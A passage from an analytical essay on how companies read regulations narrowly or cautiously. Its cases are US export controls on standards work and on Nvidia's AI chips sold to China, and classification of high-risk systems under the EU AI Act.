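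The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) agreed that the 2022 permission was not broad enough for American companies to take part freely. It moved the provision to the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that defines their scope, so qualifying releases are now "not subject to the EAR", whoever receives them. Companies therefore no longer have to check every participant against several lists, but they still have to check what they disclose. BIS also confirmed that the provision covers work on published standards, and that a standards body can charge membership fees if anyone interested may join.

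Some doubts survived the 2024 rule:

- More sensitive technology still needs a licence, so engineers have to know how the regulations classify what they want to say.
- Commenters had asked BIS to cover general exchanges about emerging issues and cyber threats. The definition still requires a purpose connected with a standard, so a warning about an attack might not qualify.
- One commenter described "plugfests", private events where competitors test unreleased products against each other. BIS accepted most of the comments on testing but did not mention plugfests.
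- Many bodies forbid buyers to copy their standards. BIS said the new provision made it unnecessary to change the definition of "published" for them, yet the provision depends on that definition. Its statement that information sold to anyone who wants it can count as published probably settles most cases.

### Whether American companies came back

None of these sources compares the number of American contributions before and after each rule. The fall from 22 comments to nine suggests that fewer organisations were unhappy, though some may have tired of writing to BIS. The content of the comments is more informative than their number. In 2024, four years after the first amendment, BIS reported that companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies because listed companies other than Huawei were present, and that some bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold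 meetings. BIS was arguing for its new rule, but it also admitted that its previous attempts had fallen short.

The rules may have worked better than this suggests, because companies that returned after 2020 had little reason to write in. Researchers could test this by extending Chen's method. They would count proposals from American companies in the same 3GPP groups before the listing, during the silence and after each rule, and compare groups where listed companies were active with those where they were not.

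### Which clarifications bind

Regulators have several ways to correct a reading. Here they run from the least binding to the most:

1. A press statement tells readers what officials want. In June 2020 the Commerce Department spoke of encouraging industry "to fully engage", but a company could not have relied on that phrase to release software, which the rule itself left out.
2. An FAQ records officials' present view, and they can withdraw it easily. The 2019 opinion lasted ten months, and BIS later left only a notice where it had been. Researchers had the same worry about the 2015 FAQ on intrusion software.
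3. A non-binding guideline, such as the EDPB's Guidelines 1/2026, usually gives fuller reasons and is harder for a regulator to disown, but a court can still disagree. A letter on particular facts, like the one on hospital checklists in 2008, has no more formal force but may be easier to act on.
4. An amended rule binds the regulator as well as the company for as long as it lasts. BIS can replace one quickly, however, and it put both the 2022 and the 2024 rule into force on the day of publication.
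5. A safe harbour is only as firm as the document that contains it. Written into a rule, it adds to the rule's force a promise not to penalise the conduct it describes. Gesmer Updegrove used the term for the 2020 rule.

The 2020 safe harbour was binding, but many companies gained little from it because their meetings did not satisfy its conditions. According to *Department of Commerce Gives Industry What it asked for*, a 2022 post on a blog about standards, many bodies refused to change their operations to fit the vague exemptions or did not change them enough. IEEE, by contrast, reversed its policy because of the answer it received to its own question. A company that wants to know whether it may attend a particular meeting may therefore learn more from a specific letter than from a general rule, but it has to trust that officials will not change their minds.

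## Why companies read some restrictions narrowly: advanced chip exports to China

American engineers stopped talking in standards meetings because they could not tell what US export controls allowed. Nvidia, whose processors are used to train many of the largest AI models, responded to another part of the same regulations by redesigning its products to fall just outside the restrictions. The chip controls therefore help explain when people exploit a rule's limits and when they avoid even activity the rule might allow.

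### The limits of October 2022

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (7 October 2022), BIS restricted sales of advanced computing chips to China. According to the preamble, the purpose was to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence gathering and surveillance. BIS wanted to keep China from developing AI for those uses.

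The binding text turned this purpose into two measurements. A chip came under the new control only if it reached both limits:

- Its computing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.
- It could exchange 600 gigabytes or more per second with other chips, leaving aside its working memory.

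The second limit matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly pass results to each other. BIS would normally refuse a licence for chips over both limits. Exporters needed little judgement to apply the test, because the rule required them to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Whether Nvidia's chips needed a licence therefore depended on its published specifications.

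### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia's A100 chip had a computing score of about 4,990 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits. The company had known since late August that the government was restricting it. By November, Chinese server makers were advertising a replacement, the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022). The A800 had the same computing score as the A100, but the rule covered only chips that reached both limits.

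The rule also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the higher speed, so Nvidia could not comply by switching off a software setting on the A100. The company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia later did the same with the more powerful H100. The Chinese version, the H800, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Fortune (2023) described this as "a clever tweak" and a new label for the Chinese market.

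Wayne Lam, an analyst, told Lee that the A800's slower connection was a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. But for work that fits on one chip, the A800 calculated as fast as the A100. Nvidia had about $400 million of sales to China at stake in a single quarter.

Officials could fairly say that the rule's purpose was clear. The preamble named AI among the capabilities they wanted to restrict, and Nvidia had changed the chip in the one respect that took it outside the rule's text. BIS had also asked for comments on whether a "broader or different scope of control" was needed, so companies had notice that the limits might change.

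But the rule's text supports Nvidia more strongly than the company's critics usually acknowledge. BIS created a second, lower category for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations or exchange at least 150 gigabytes of data per second. It required licences for these chips only under its anti-terrorism controls, which apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The A800 fell into this category, so BIS had considered chips of this kind and let most Chinese buyers have them, although it separately restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800, and the department declined to comment.

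By the four-question test, Nvidia did not misread the rule. The wording allowed the sale, no official had interpreted it differently, and there is no record of Nvidia being punished for selling the chip. Nvidia complied only with the letter of the rule, at least if the purpose was to keep China from training powerful models.

### The revision of October 2023 and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the chip-to-chip limit. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that limit. A data centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, however slowly it communicated with other chips, so the rule covered the A800 and the H800.

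BIS also wanted to stop companies from selling smaller chips that a buyer could combine. It therefore added a limit on performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS said that this limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds". A chip that scored only 1,600 would need a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Export Compliance Daily gives the figures for a further band of less powerful chips, which exporters could sell to China if they notified BIS first. A chip fell into this band if it had either

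- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Within weeks Nvidia had designed three more chips to fit the new limits, the H20, L20 and L2, TweakTown reported. The H20 scored about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density was about 2.9, just under 3.2, so it needed neither a licence nor notification. Because BIS no longer limited chip-to-chip speed, the H20 could exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the H800's rate.

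| Chip | Computing score | Chip-to-chip speed (gigabytes per second) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 4,990 | 600 | Over both limits of 2022 |
| A800 | about 4,990 | 400 | Under the speed limit of 2022, caught in 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Over both limits of 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Under the speed limit of 2022, caught in 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Under all the limits of 2023, restricted by letter in 2025 |
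| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Over the limits, open to case-by-case licences from 2026 |

The 2023 revision still sharply lowered the performance score of the best chip Nvidia could sell in China without a licence, from about 15,800 to about 2,370. But the new best chip, the H20, was well suited to running trained models because it read from its memory faster than the H100 did.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told chip companies at a defence forum in California, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* reports that she also wanted industry to share the government's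 national security goal, which would require companies to do more than keep chips below a technical threshold.

The speech had no legal force, and Nvidia went on to sell the H20. In April 2025, sixteen months after the speech, the government used its power to instruct a single company and told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and any chip with the same memory or chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

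### DeepSeek's chips, and smuggling

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Western observers in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months. Selling H800s to China was legal until October 2023.

The V3 report also describes how DeepSeek partly made up for the connection speed Nvidia had cut from the H800. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication between chips.

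DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s, and acknowledged that it had used A100s in preparatory work. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company also had large numbers of H100s, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell to China without a licence. Nvidia replied that, by its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Public evidence does not settle this, because DeepSeek's figures for V3 leave out earlier experiments and the official published no evidence. On DeepSeek's account, the gap in the 2022 text let a Chinese company train the kind of model the controls were meant to prevent. If the official was right, enforcement also failed, and redrawing the thresholds would not have helped.

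Smuggling and narrow readings of the rule need separate remedies. A company that sold an H800 in early 2023 obeyed the rule, whatever its motives, while a trader who ships an H100 to China without a licence breaks it on any reading. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Inspections and prosecutions can deter smuggling, but they don't prevent sales of an H20 that meets every published limit.

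Suspected cases can take years to resolve. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have requested records of a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia chips to find out whether US officials mishandled it. The request does not establish that anyone broke the law.

### A rule to spread American AI

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI diffusion rule. BIS presented the rule partly as a way to enable exports. It said new licence exceptions would "facilitate" exports to places that raised no security concern, and the rule as a whole would support the "responsible diffusion" of AI and advanced chips.

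The binding text also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. Most other countries had a national quota worth about 50,000 top chips up to 2027, with extra allowances for approved data centre operators and small orders. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a further aim of keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

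Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach". The company had a commercial reason to say so, but it had read the text accurately. In 2024 a buyer in Poland, which was not among the eighteen allies, could order H100s without an American licence. Under the new rule, the same buyer would have needed an exception or a share of the quota. The exceptions mostly softened restrictions that the rule itself introduced, much as the GDPR's research exceptions on erasure do. Nvidia's commercial interest explains both why it looked for room in a restriction that cost it sales and why it disregarded the enabling language of a rule that would cost it more.

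The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS issued three guidance papers the same day, on chips used to train AI models, on preventing diversion, and on China's own advanced chips.

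The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months after the announcement, while companies planned data centres relying on a promise not to enforce it. Repeal also seemed likely to reopen a gap, because a Chinese company can rent computing time on chips in another country without those chips ever entering China. A commenter had raised this with BIS after the 2022 rule, and BIS answered in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. The diffusion rule dealt with part of the problem by presuming that certain cloud services would lead to an unlicensed export of model weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the loophole appeared to be open again.

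### The H200 and the changing purpose

Until 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Under a new rule in the Federal Register, it considers applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. The H200's total processing performance is more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20, whose export to China Washington had stopped nine months earlier.

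An exporter has to certify, among other things, that

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders as a result
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as many units of the product as customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

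BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they no longer expect a refusal. Oddly, under the rule BIS still presumes it will refuse H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia, but it will consider an application from the same company for a site in Shanghai.

The stated purpose had changed too. In 2022 the government wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing, and in 2023 Raimondo wanted to deny it the chips altogether. By 2026 the aim was to stay ahead of China. The 2026 conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States, and BIS justified the rule by the benefits of American leadership in AI. BIS had said in 2023 that the original controls also sought not to undercut American leadership, but in 2022 that was a reason to keep the ban narrow. In 2026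 it became a reason to allow sales.

This policy change weakens the claim that companies should follow a rule's purpose as well as its limits. If Nvidia had held back the H20 in 2023 out of respect for Raimondo's goal, it would have given up sales of a chip with about a seventh of the computing power of one the government was licensing little more than two years later. The change does not excuse the A800, because the purpose in force in 2022 was to restrict such exports. But it shows how much a company risks by giving up revenue for a goal that the next administration may drop.

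US approval led to less trade than one might expect. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. The company left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

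Chinese import restrictions were probably a bigger obstacle than American law. Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for its approval. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington had presumably already licensed them. The chips also face a 25% US tariff, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they must go to the United States for laboratory tests before they can be sent to China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

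### A new line for rented computing

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally acted on remote access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

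According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. BIS also brought back licence requirements for some countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for customers headquartered in the United States. The new rule covers less of the world than the diffusion rule did, but exporters probably wouldn't find it much simpler.

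The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share workloads. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice, but it also suggests an obvious redesign, since an operator with two unconnected sites of 700 H200s each would be below the threshold at both. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or how it combines sites.

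### What favours a narrow reading

Nvidia could design chips to fit the 2022 limits because the limits were numerical and its engineers could measure chips against them. The same rule also restricted Americans' "support" for advanced chip production in China, but BIS set no number that companies could use to tell what counted as support. One commenter told BIS that the control was so broad that it was almost impossible for companies and individuals to understand what they could do. BIS later narrowed the provision and wrote some of its earlier FAQ answers into it.

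Nvidia also benefited directly from a bold reading, like Calfee and Craswell's railway and unlike a data protection officer. It could estimate the sales it would lose each quarter under a cautious reading. An American company that sent engineers to a standards meeting stood to gain too, but the benefit of any one remark was hard to estimate.

Comments on the 2022 rule suggest that expertise also mattered. One commenter warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other firms might "over-comply" by stopping legitimate exports. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Nobody seems to have counted any lost exports, but if the prediction was right, the same rule led a company with chip designers and export lawyers to look for what it still allowed, and led distributors without them to give up lawful trade.

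The last condition is that companies are penalized only for exceeding the published limit. Selling a chip that exchanged 599 gigabytes a second broke no rule and carried none of the risk that an officer sees in the maximum GDPR fine. This condition has weakened since 2022. The H20 never exceeded a published limit, yet the April 2025 letter cost Nvidia billions. A company planning a chip just under a threshold now has to allow for the chance that the government will move the threshold, and that probably deters companies more than Raimondo's speech did.

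These conditions all occurred together in one company, so we cannot tell from the chip controls which matters most. The controls do show a drawback of closing the gap. BIS replaced the speed limit with a density limit and a test of whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. This made redesign harder, but CSET notes that it also brought high-performing gaming chips and many less powerful data centre chips under the controls.

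## How organisations that use AI read the EU AI Act

Unlike Nvidia, which could check a chip against a published number, a company that buys or builds AI software in Europe usually has no such number, because its duties under the EU AI Act depend mostly on what the software is for. Somebody has to describe that purpose and match it to a category, and two people can do this carefully and still disagree.

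### What the Act is for and how it sorts systems

Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, repeats these aims in its preamble. Like the GDPR, the Act has an enabling purpose as well as a protective one.

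AI systems fall into four tiers:

- Prohibited practices, such as social scoring. There are nine, and the newest, AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has been illegal since 2 December 2026.
- High-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet duties on risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring.
- Systems with transparency duties. Chatbots, for example, must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.
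- Everything else, which the Act leaves largely alone.

An AI system can belong to both middle risk tiers. The European Commission tells the public on its *AI Act* page that most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

The organisation that develops a system is its provider, and the one that uses it is its deployer. Providers classify their own systems and carry most of the duties. An employer that buys recruitment software is normally a deployer, but under Article 25 it can become a provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk before.

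An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

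Article 6(3) lets a provider take an Annex III system back out of the tier if the system does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. Software that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is an example.
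4. It prepares for an assessment, as indexing and searching do.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A provider that relies on an exception must also document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A provider that decides its product is not on the Annex III list doesn't have to register it, so a company whose product has an unclear status has some reason to claim that it is not on the list rather than rely on an exception.

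### One recruitment tool, two readings

Employment matters to companies in every sector, as lawyers note in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), so it is a good test of these rules. Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting people, including AI intended to "analyse and filter job applications".

Suppose a logistics firm receives 600 applications for a warehouse manager's job. The advertisement asks for a forklift licence and three years' experience. The firm's software reads the CVs and sorts them into three folders, for applicants who meet both requirements, one of them, or neither. A recruiter can open every folder and makes all the decisions.

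The software company's lawyer thinks the tool is exempt because the employer chose the requirements and the software only looks for facts the applicants supplied. It does not predict anything or reject anyone. Recital 53 of the Act gives software that "classifies incoming documents into categories" as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the tool does the same thing.

The employer's data protection officer thinks the tool that sorts job applications into folders is high-risk, because Annex III lists the filtering of applications and the folders sort people by how well they suit the job. A recruiter with 600 files will start with the first folder and may never reach the third. The officer may also suspect that the tool profiles applicants, since their experience is evidence of how well they would perform.

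Until May 2026 neither of them had official guidance on this point. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mostly support the officer. The Commission treats converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory work, but treats assessing how well a candidate's experience matches the selection criteria as high-risk. In one example, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the software searches CV databases and produces a shortlist, a use to which none of the exceptions applies.

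The lawyer could still argue by analogy with the draft's passages on job advertisements, where the Commission is more lenient about software that only checks whether somebody holds a professional accreditation. A folder for people with a forklift licence looks similar. But the Commission doesn't say whether this leniency extends to sorting applications, and the draft has a separate test for advertising.

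| What the software does with applications | Likely result under the 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Converts CVs to one format | Exempt |
| Groups CVs by type of degree | Exempt |
| Separates applicants with a required licence from the rest | Arguable |
| Separates applicants by whether they meet the selection criteria | Probably high-risk |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk |

A small change to the tool can therefore move it between tiers. The company also cannot avoid a stricter tier by splitting the tool up. If an exempt module that extracts data feeds another that ranks people, the Commission assesses the two as one system.

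By the four-question test, neither reader has made a mistake. The wording gives each of them something to rely on, the official interpretation is only a draft, and no authority can yet have punished anyone for breaching the high-risk duties, because these do not apply until December 2027. The software company risks having to pay for compliance, while the officer risks having to explain an unlawful hiring system. Someone who read only the Commission's public page would side with the officer, because the page lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as high-risk and mentions no exception.

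### What 78 practitioners did with the rules

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, all of Siemens, tested in *Self-Service or Not?* (2025) whether people without legal training can classify AI systems themselves. They turned Articles 5, 6 and 50 of the Act into a web questionnaire that assigns a system to a risk tier, and two lawyers checked its logic. The participants all worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees.

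In the first round, 11 practitioners classified real projects while the researchers watched. One project analysed video from train cameras to detect fights, and another was a chatbot that answered staff questions about cybersecurity. In the second round, 67 people used the tool on their own. The researchers logged which help buttons participants clicked and asked them about the experience afterwards.

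Participants had trouble with the definition of an AI system and with the term "safety component", which has a different meaning in the EU's machinery law. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could use it by mistake without noticing. Of the 67 people in the second round, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question on whether other EU laws require an outside assessment, which they could answer only if they knew those laws well. In the first round, only half of those who replied to a follow-up felt confident about using the tool without help, even though the researchers had sometimes explained the questions.

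The researchers did not compare the 67 classifications with a set of correct answers, so the study gives no error rate and cannot show how often people were too strict or too lax. The only clue about direction comes from the first round, when several participants answered questions about prohibited practices by considering how somebody might misuse their system instead of what they intended it for. This often led them to a wrong answer. These errors would mostly be too strict, since almost any system looks dangerous if one imagines the worst user. A manager who acted on an overly strict answer would drop a lawful product.

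Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of Article 5, which focuses on actions and outcomes, while Article 6 focuses on the system. This seems fair, and the Act has since become more confusing on this point. Participants were wrong to consider misuse under the older prohibitions, but providers must consider it under the new ban on sexual images. A provider breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards, even if the provider never intended this.

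Participants clicked most often on the help buttons for definitions and worked examples, which suggests that official guidance should include both. Links to the text of the Act helped them least. About 9% clicked to contact an expert, although participants rated having one available very highly.

Questionnaires like this one are becoming common. Schnitzer and colleagues mention others from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and TÜV, a German testing body. Under Edelman's theory, we would expect such tools to shape what companies think the Act means, because an engineer who answers ten questions on a screen never sees Article 6. If a tool's wording is slightly too strict, the whole company will interpret the Act slightly too strictly.

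### Whether a quarter of systems are high-risk

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published by a non-profit institute in Munich, reports a much higher figure. The researchers used AI to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German startups. Five language models then voted on the tier of each use, and human reviewers checked the results. For 69 startups there was too little information to decide. Of the remaining 559:

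- 142 (25.4%) were high-risk
- 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties
- 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups. But the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated a share of applications, and the institute counted each startup once, by its riskiest product. The startups had an average of 3.9 uses each. If every use had the same independent chance $p$ of being high-risk, a quarter of startups would have at least one such use when

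$$1-(1-p)^{3.9} = 0.254,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 7%. That is inside the Commission's range. The real share of uses is probably higher than 7%, because a company that makes one recruitment tool tends to make others, but it is likely to be well below 25%.

The count may also be too high because the institute, lacking official guidance on the four exceptions in Article 6(3), ignored them. Every exempt CV converter would therefore have counted as high-risk. On the other hand, startups write their websites to sell their products and may leave out details that matter for classification. The institute's 2023 classification used a draft of the Act with different criteria, so comparing the two can't show a trend.

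The study's five models classified startups more strictly than its human reviewers did. The models put 197 startups in the high-risk tier, and the human check reduced that to 142. They disagreed with the reviewers on 58 of the 559 startups and were stricter in 57 of those cases. They wrongly called 49 low-risk startups high-risk and missed none that the reviewers considered high-risk. The models were stricter even though the researchers had told the program to choose the lower tier in a tie.

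A company that asks a chatbot whether its product is high-risk may therefore get an answer that errs towards caution. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The reviewers also saw each model's answer before giving their own, so they may have missed some errors. This evidence comes from software rather than practitioners, but it is the only evidence here that covers errors in both directions.

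The institute has an interest in the result. It ran the study as part of a programme, funded by Bavaria's digital ministry, that helps companies comply with the Act. It also recommended more support for startups and a delay to the high-risk rules, and a high figure strengthens the case for both. However, it published its code and error counts, which is rare for industry surveys and lets others correct the headline figure.

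A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 on first-year compliance for one high-risk product. The median startup in the institute's three groups had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, so the first year of compliance could cost between 9% and 22% of the money it had raised. Costs on that scale give a provider a strong reason to look for an exception.

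### Do the draft guidelines narrow the tier or widen it?

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*) and invited comments until 23 July. There was no sign of a final version by early December. The final text will not bind courts, although national authorities will probably follow it.

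Lawyers commenting on the draft guidelines have stressed both the limits of the high-risk category and its breadth. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* counts among its most important points that AI in human resources is not automatically high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* also stresses that not every tool used in employment is high-risk, but adds that the high-risk tier protects freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) warns employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes the final choice. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes the exceptions as available only "in limited circumstances".

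These readings are compatible because they concern different mistakes. The draft will relieve a personnel manager who believed that all software in the department was high-risk. The Commission explains that only the listed uses count, that most systems in the eight areas are outside the high-risk tier, and that high-risk systems are not prohibited. A software company that hoped to stay outside the tier by adding a human reviewer will find the draft much less welcome. The Commission says human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that providers must interpret the exceptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. The EDPS took the same approach to exemptions under the GDPR.

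Under the EU AI Act, software that writes a job advertisement from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt from the high-risk rules. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it influences who can get the job. Many personnel managers would regard these as the same product, and a user could turn one into the other by leaving the qualifications out of the request.

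The draft is also unclear about what the exceptions require. The Commission first says that a system meeting any one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of its risk. It then says that providers must interpret those conditions by considering whether the system materially influences the decision, and a cautious lawyer will treat this as a fifth condition.

The passage most likely to affect ordinary companies concerns general-purpose assistants. DLA Piper (2026) reads it as creating a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has clearly and consistently excluded them in all its documents. Excluding them only in the terms of service may not be enough, particularly if the provider's advertising mentions recruitment. If that reading is right, providers of general assistants will have to either meet the high-risk duties or tell customers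 not to use the product for hiring.

Many providers of AI assistants would presumably tell customers not to use them for high-risk purposes such as assessing job applicants. The amended Act gives them a further reason to do so, because a provider that has clearly said its system must not become high-risk need not hand over documentation to a customer who makes it so. An employer's software contract would then prohibit using the assistant to assess applicants. The Act doesn't forbid that use, but most staff will see only the contract. They could take a rule meant to encourage trustworthy AI in hiring as a ban, and they would be right to obey it.

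### Shelving and relabelling

The same uncertainty could lead organisations to drop permitted uses, or to describe their systems so that they seem to fall outside the tier. There is little evidence of either. Neither Schnitzer and colleagues nor the appliedAI Institute recorded whether anyone cancelled a project or rewrote a product description after learning a system's tier. Participants in the first round of the Siemens researchers' study said that knowing whether the Act applied could influence future product development, but this is only weak evidence that organisations do either.

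The Commission expects some relabelling. Its draft has a section on circumvention, and the Commission justifies assessing linked modules together as a way to stop providers escaping through "system design". But a rule against a practice doesn't show that the practice is common. BIS wrote its chip density limit after Nvidia had redesigned some chips, whereas the Commission is writing before the duties apply.

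A redesign can serve the purpose of the tier as well as its wording. If the logistics firm's supplier replaces the three folders with a plain table of each applicant's licences and past jobs, the software has less influence over who gets an interview. If the supplier only renames the folders "document categories", the software has as much influence as before, and the redesign is avoidance. Because the AI Act's test depends on influence rather than a number, a supplier will find it harder than Nvidia did to keep the effect and lose the classification, and harder to be sure that it has succeeded.

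Researchers could estimate how common relabelling is by comparing archived versions of recruitment software companies' websites from before and after May 2026 and counting how many companies switched from advertising "ranking" to advertising "organising". To count shelved projects, they would need companies' internal records. A survey in which managers say the Act made them abandon AI would be weak evidence, because managers who want looser rules have a reason to blame the Act, and projects can fail for many other reasons.

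### Changes to the text and the delay

Some of the confusion came from the text, as it did with the controls on intrusion software. In July 2026, in the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union acknowledged that the definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked making the high-risk tier too broad. The term was one of those that had troubled the Siemens researchers' participants. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

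The appliedAI Institute had expected the July changes to affect the timetable but not the classification of startups. That was not quite right for makers of industrial and medical products, because some of the systems it counted as high-risk may no longer qualify. The new definition does not affect recruitment software, which is high-risk under Annex III.

Legislators also softened Article 4, which had required all providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the preamble, the old duty suited some organisations badly and was a burden on smaller ones. That explanation relies on what companies told the Commission, and companies are not neutral about their own burdens. Still, a small business would have struggled to know when its staff knew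 enough.

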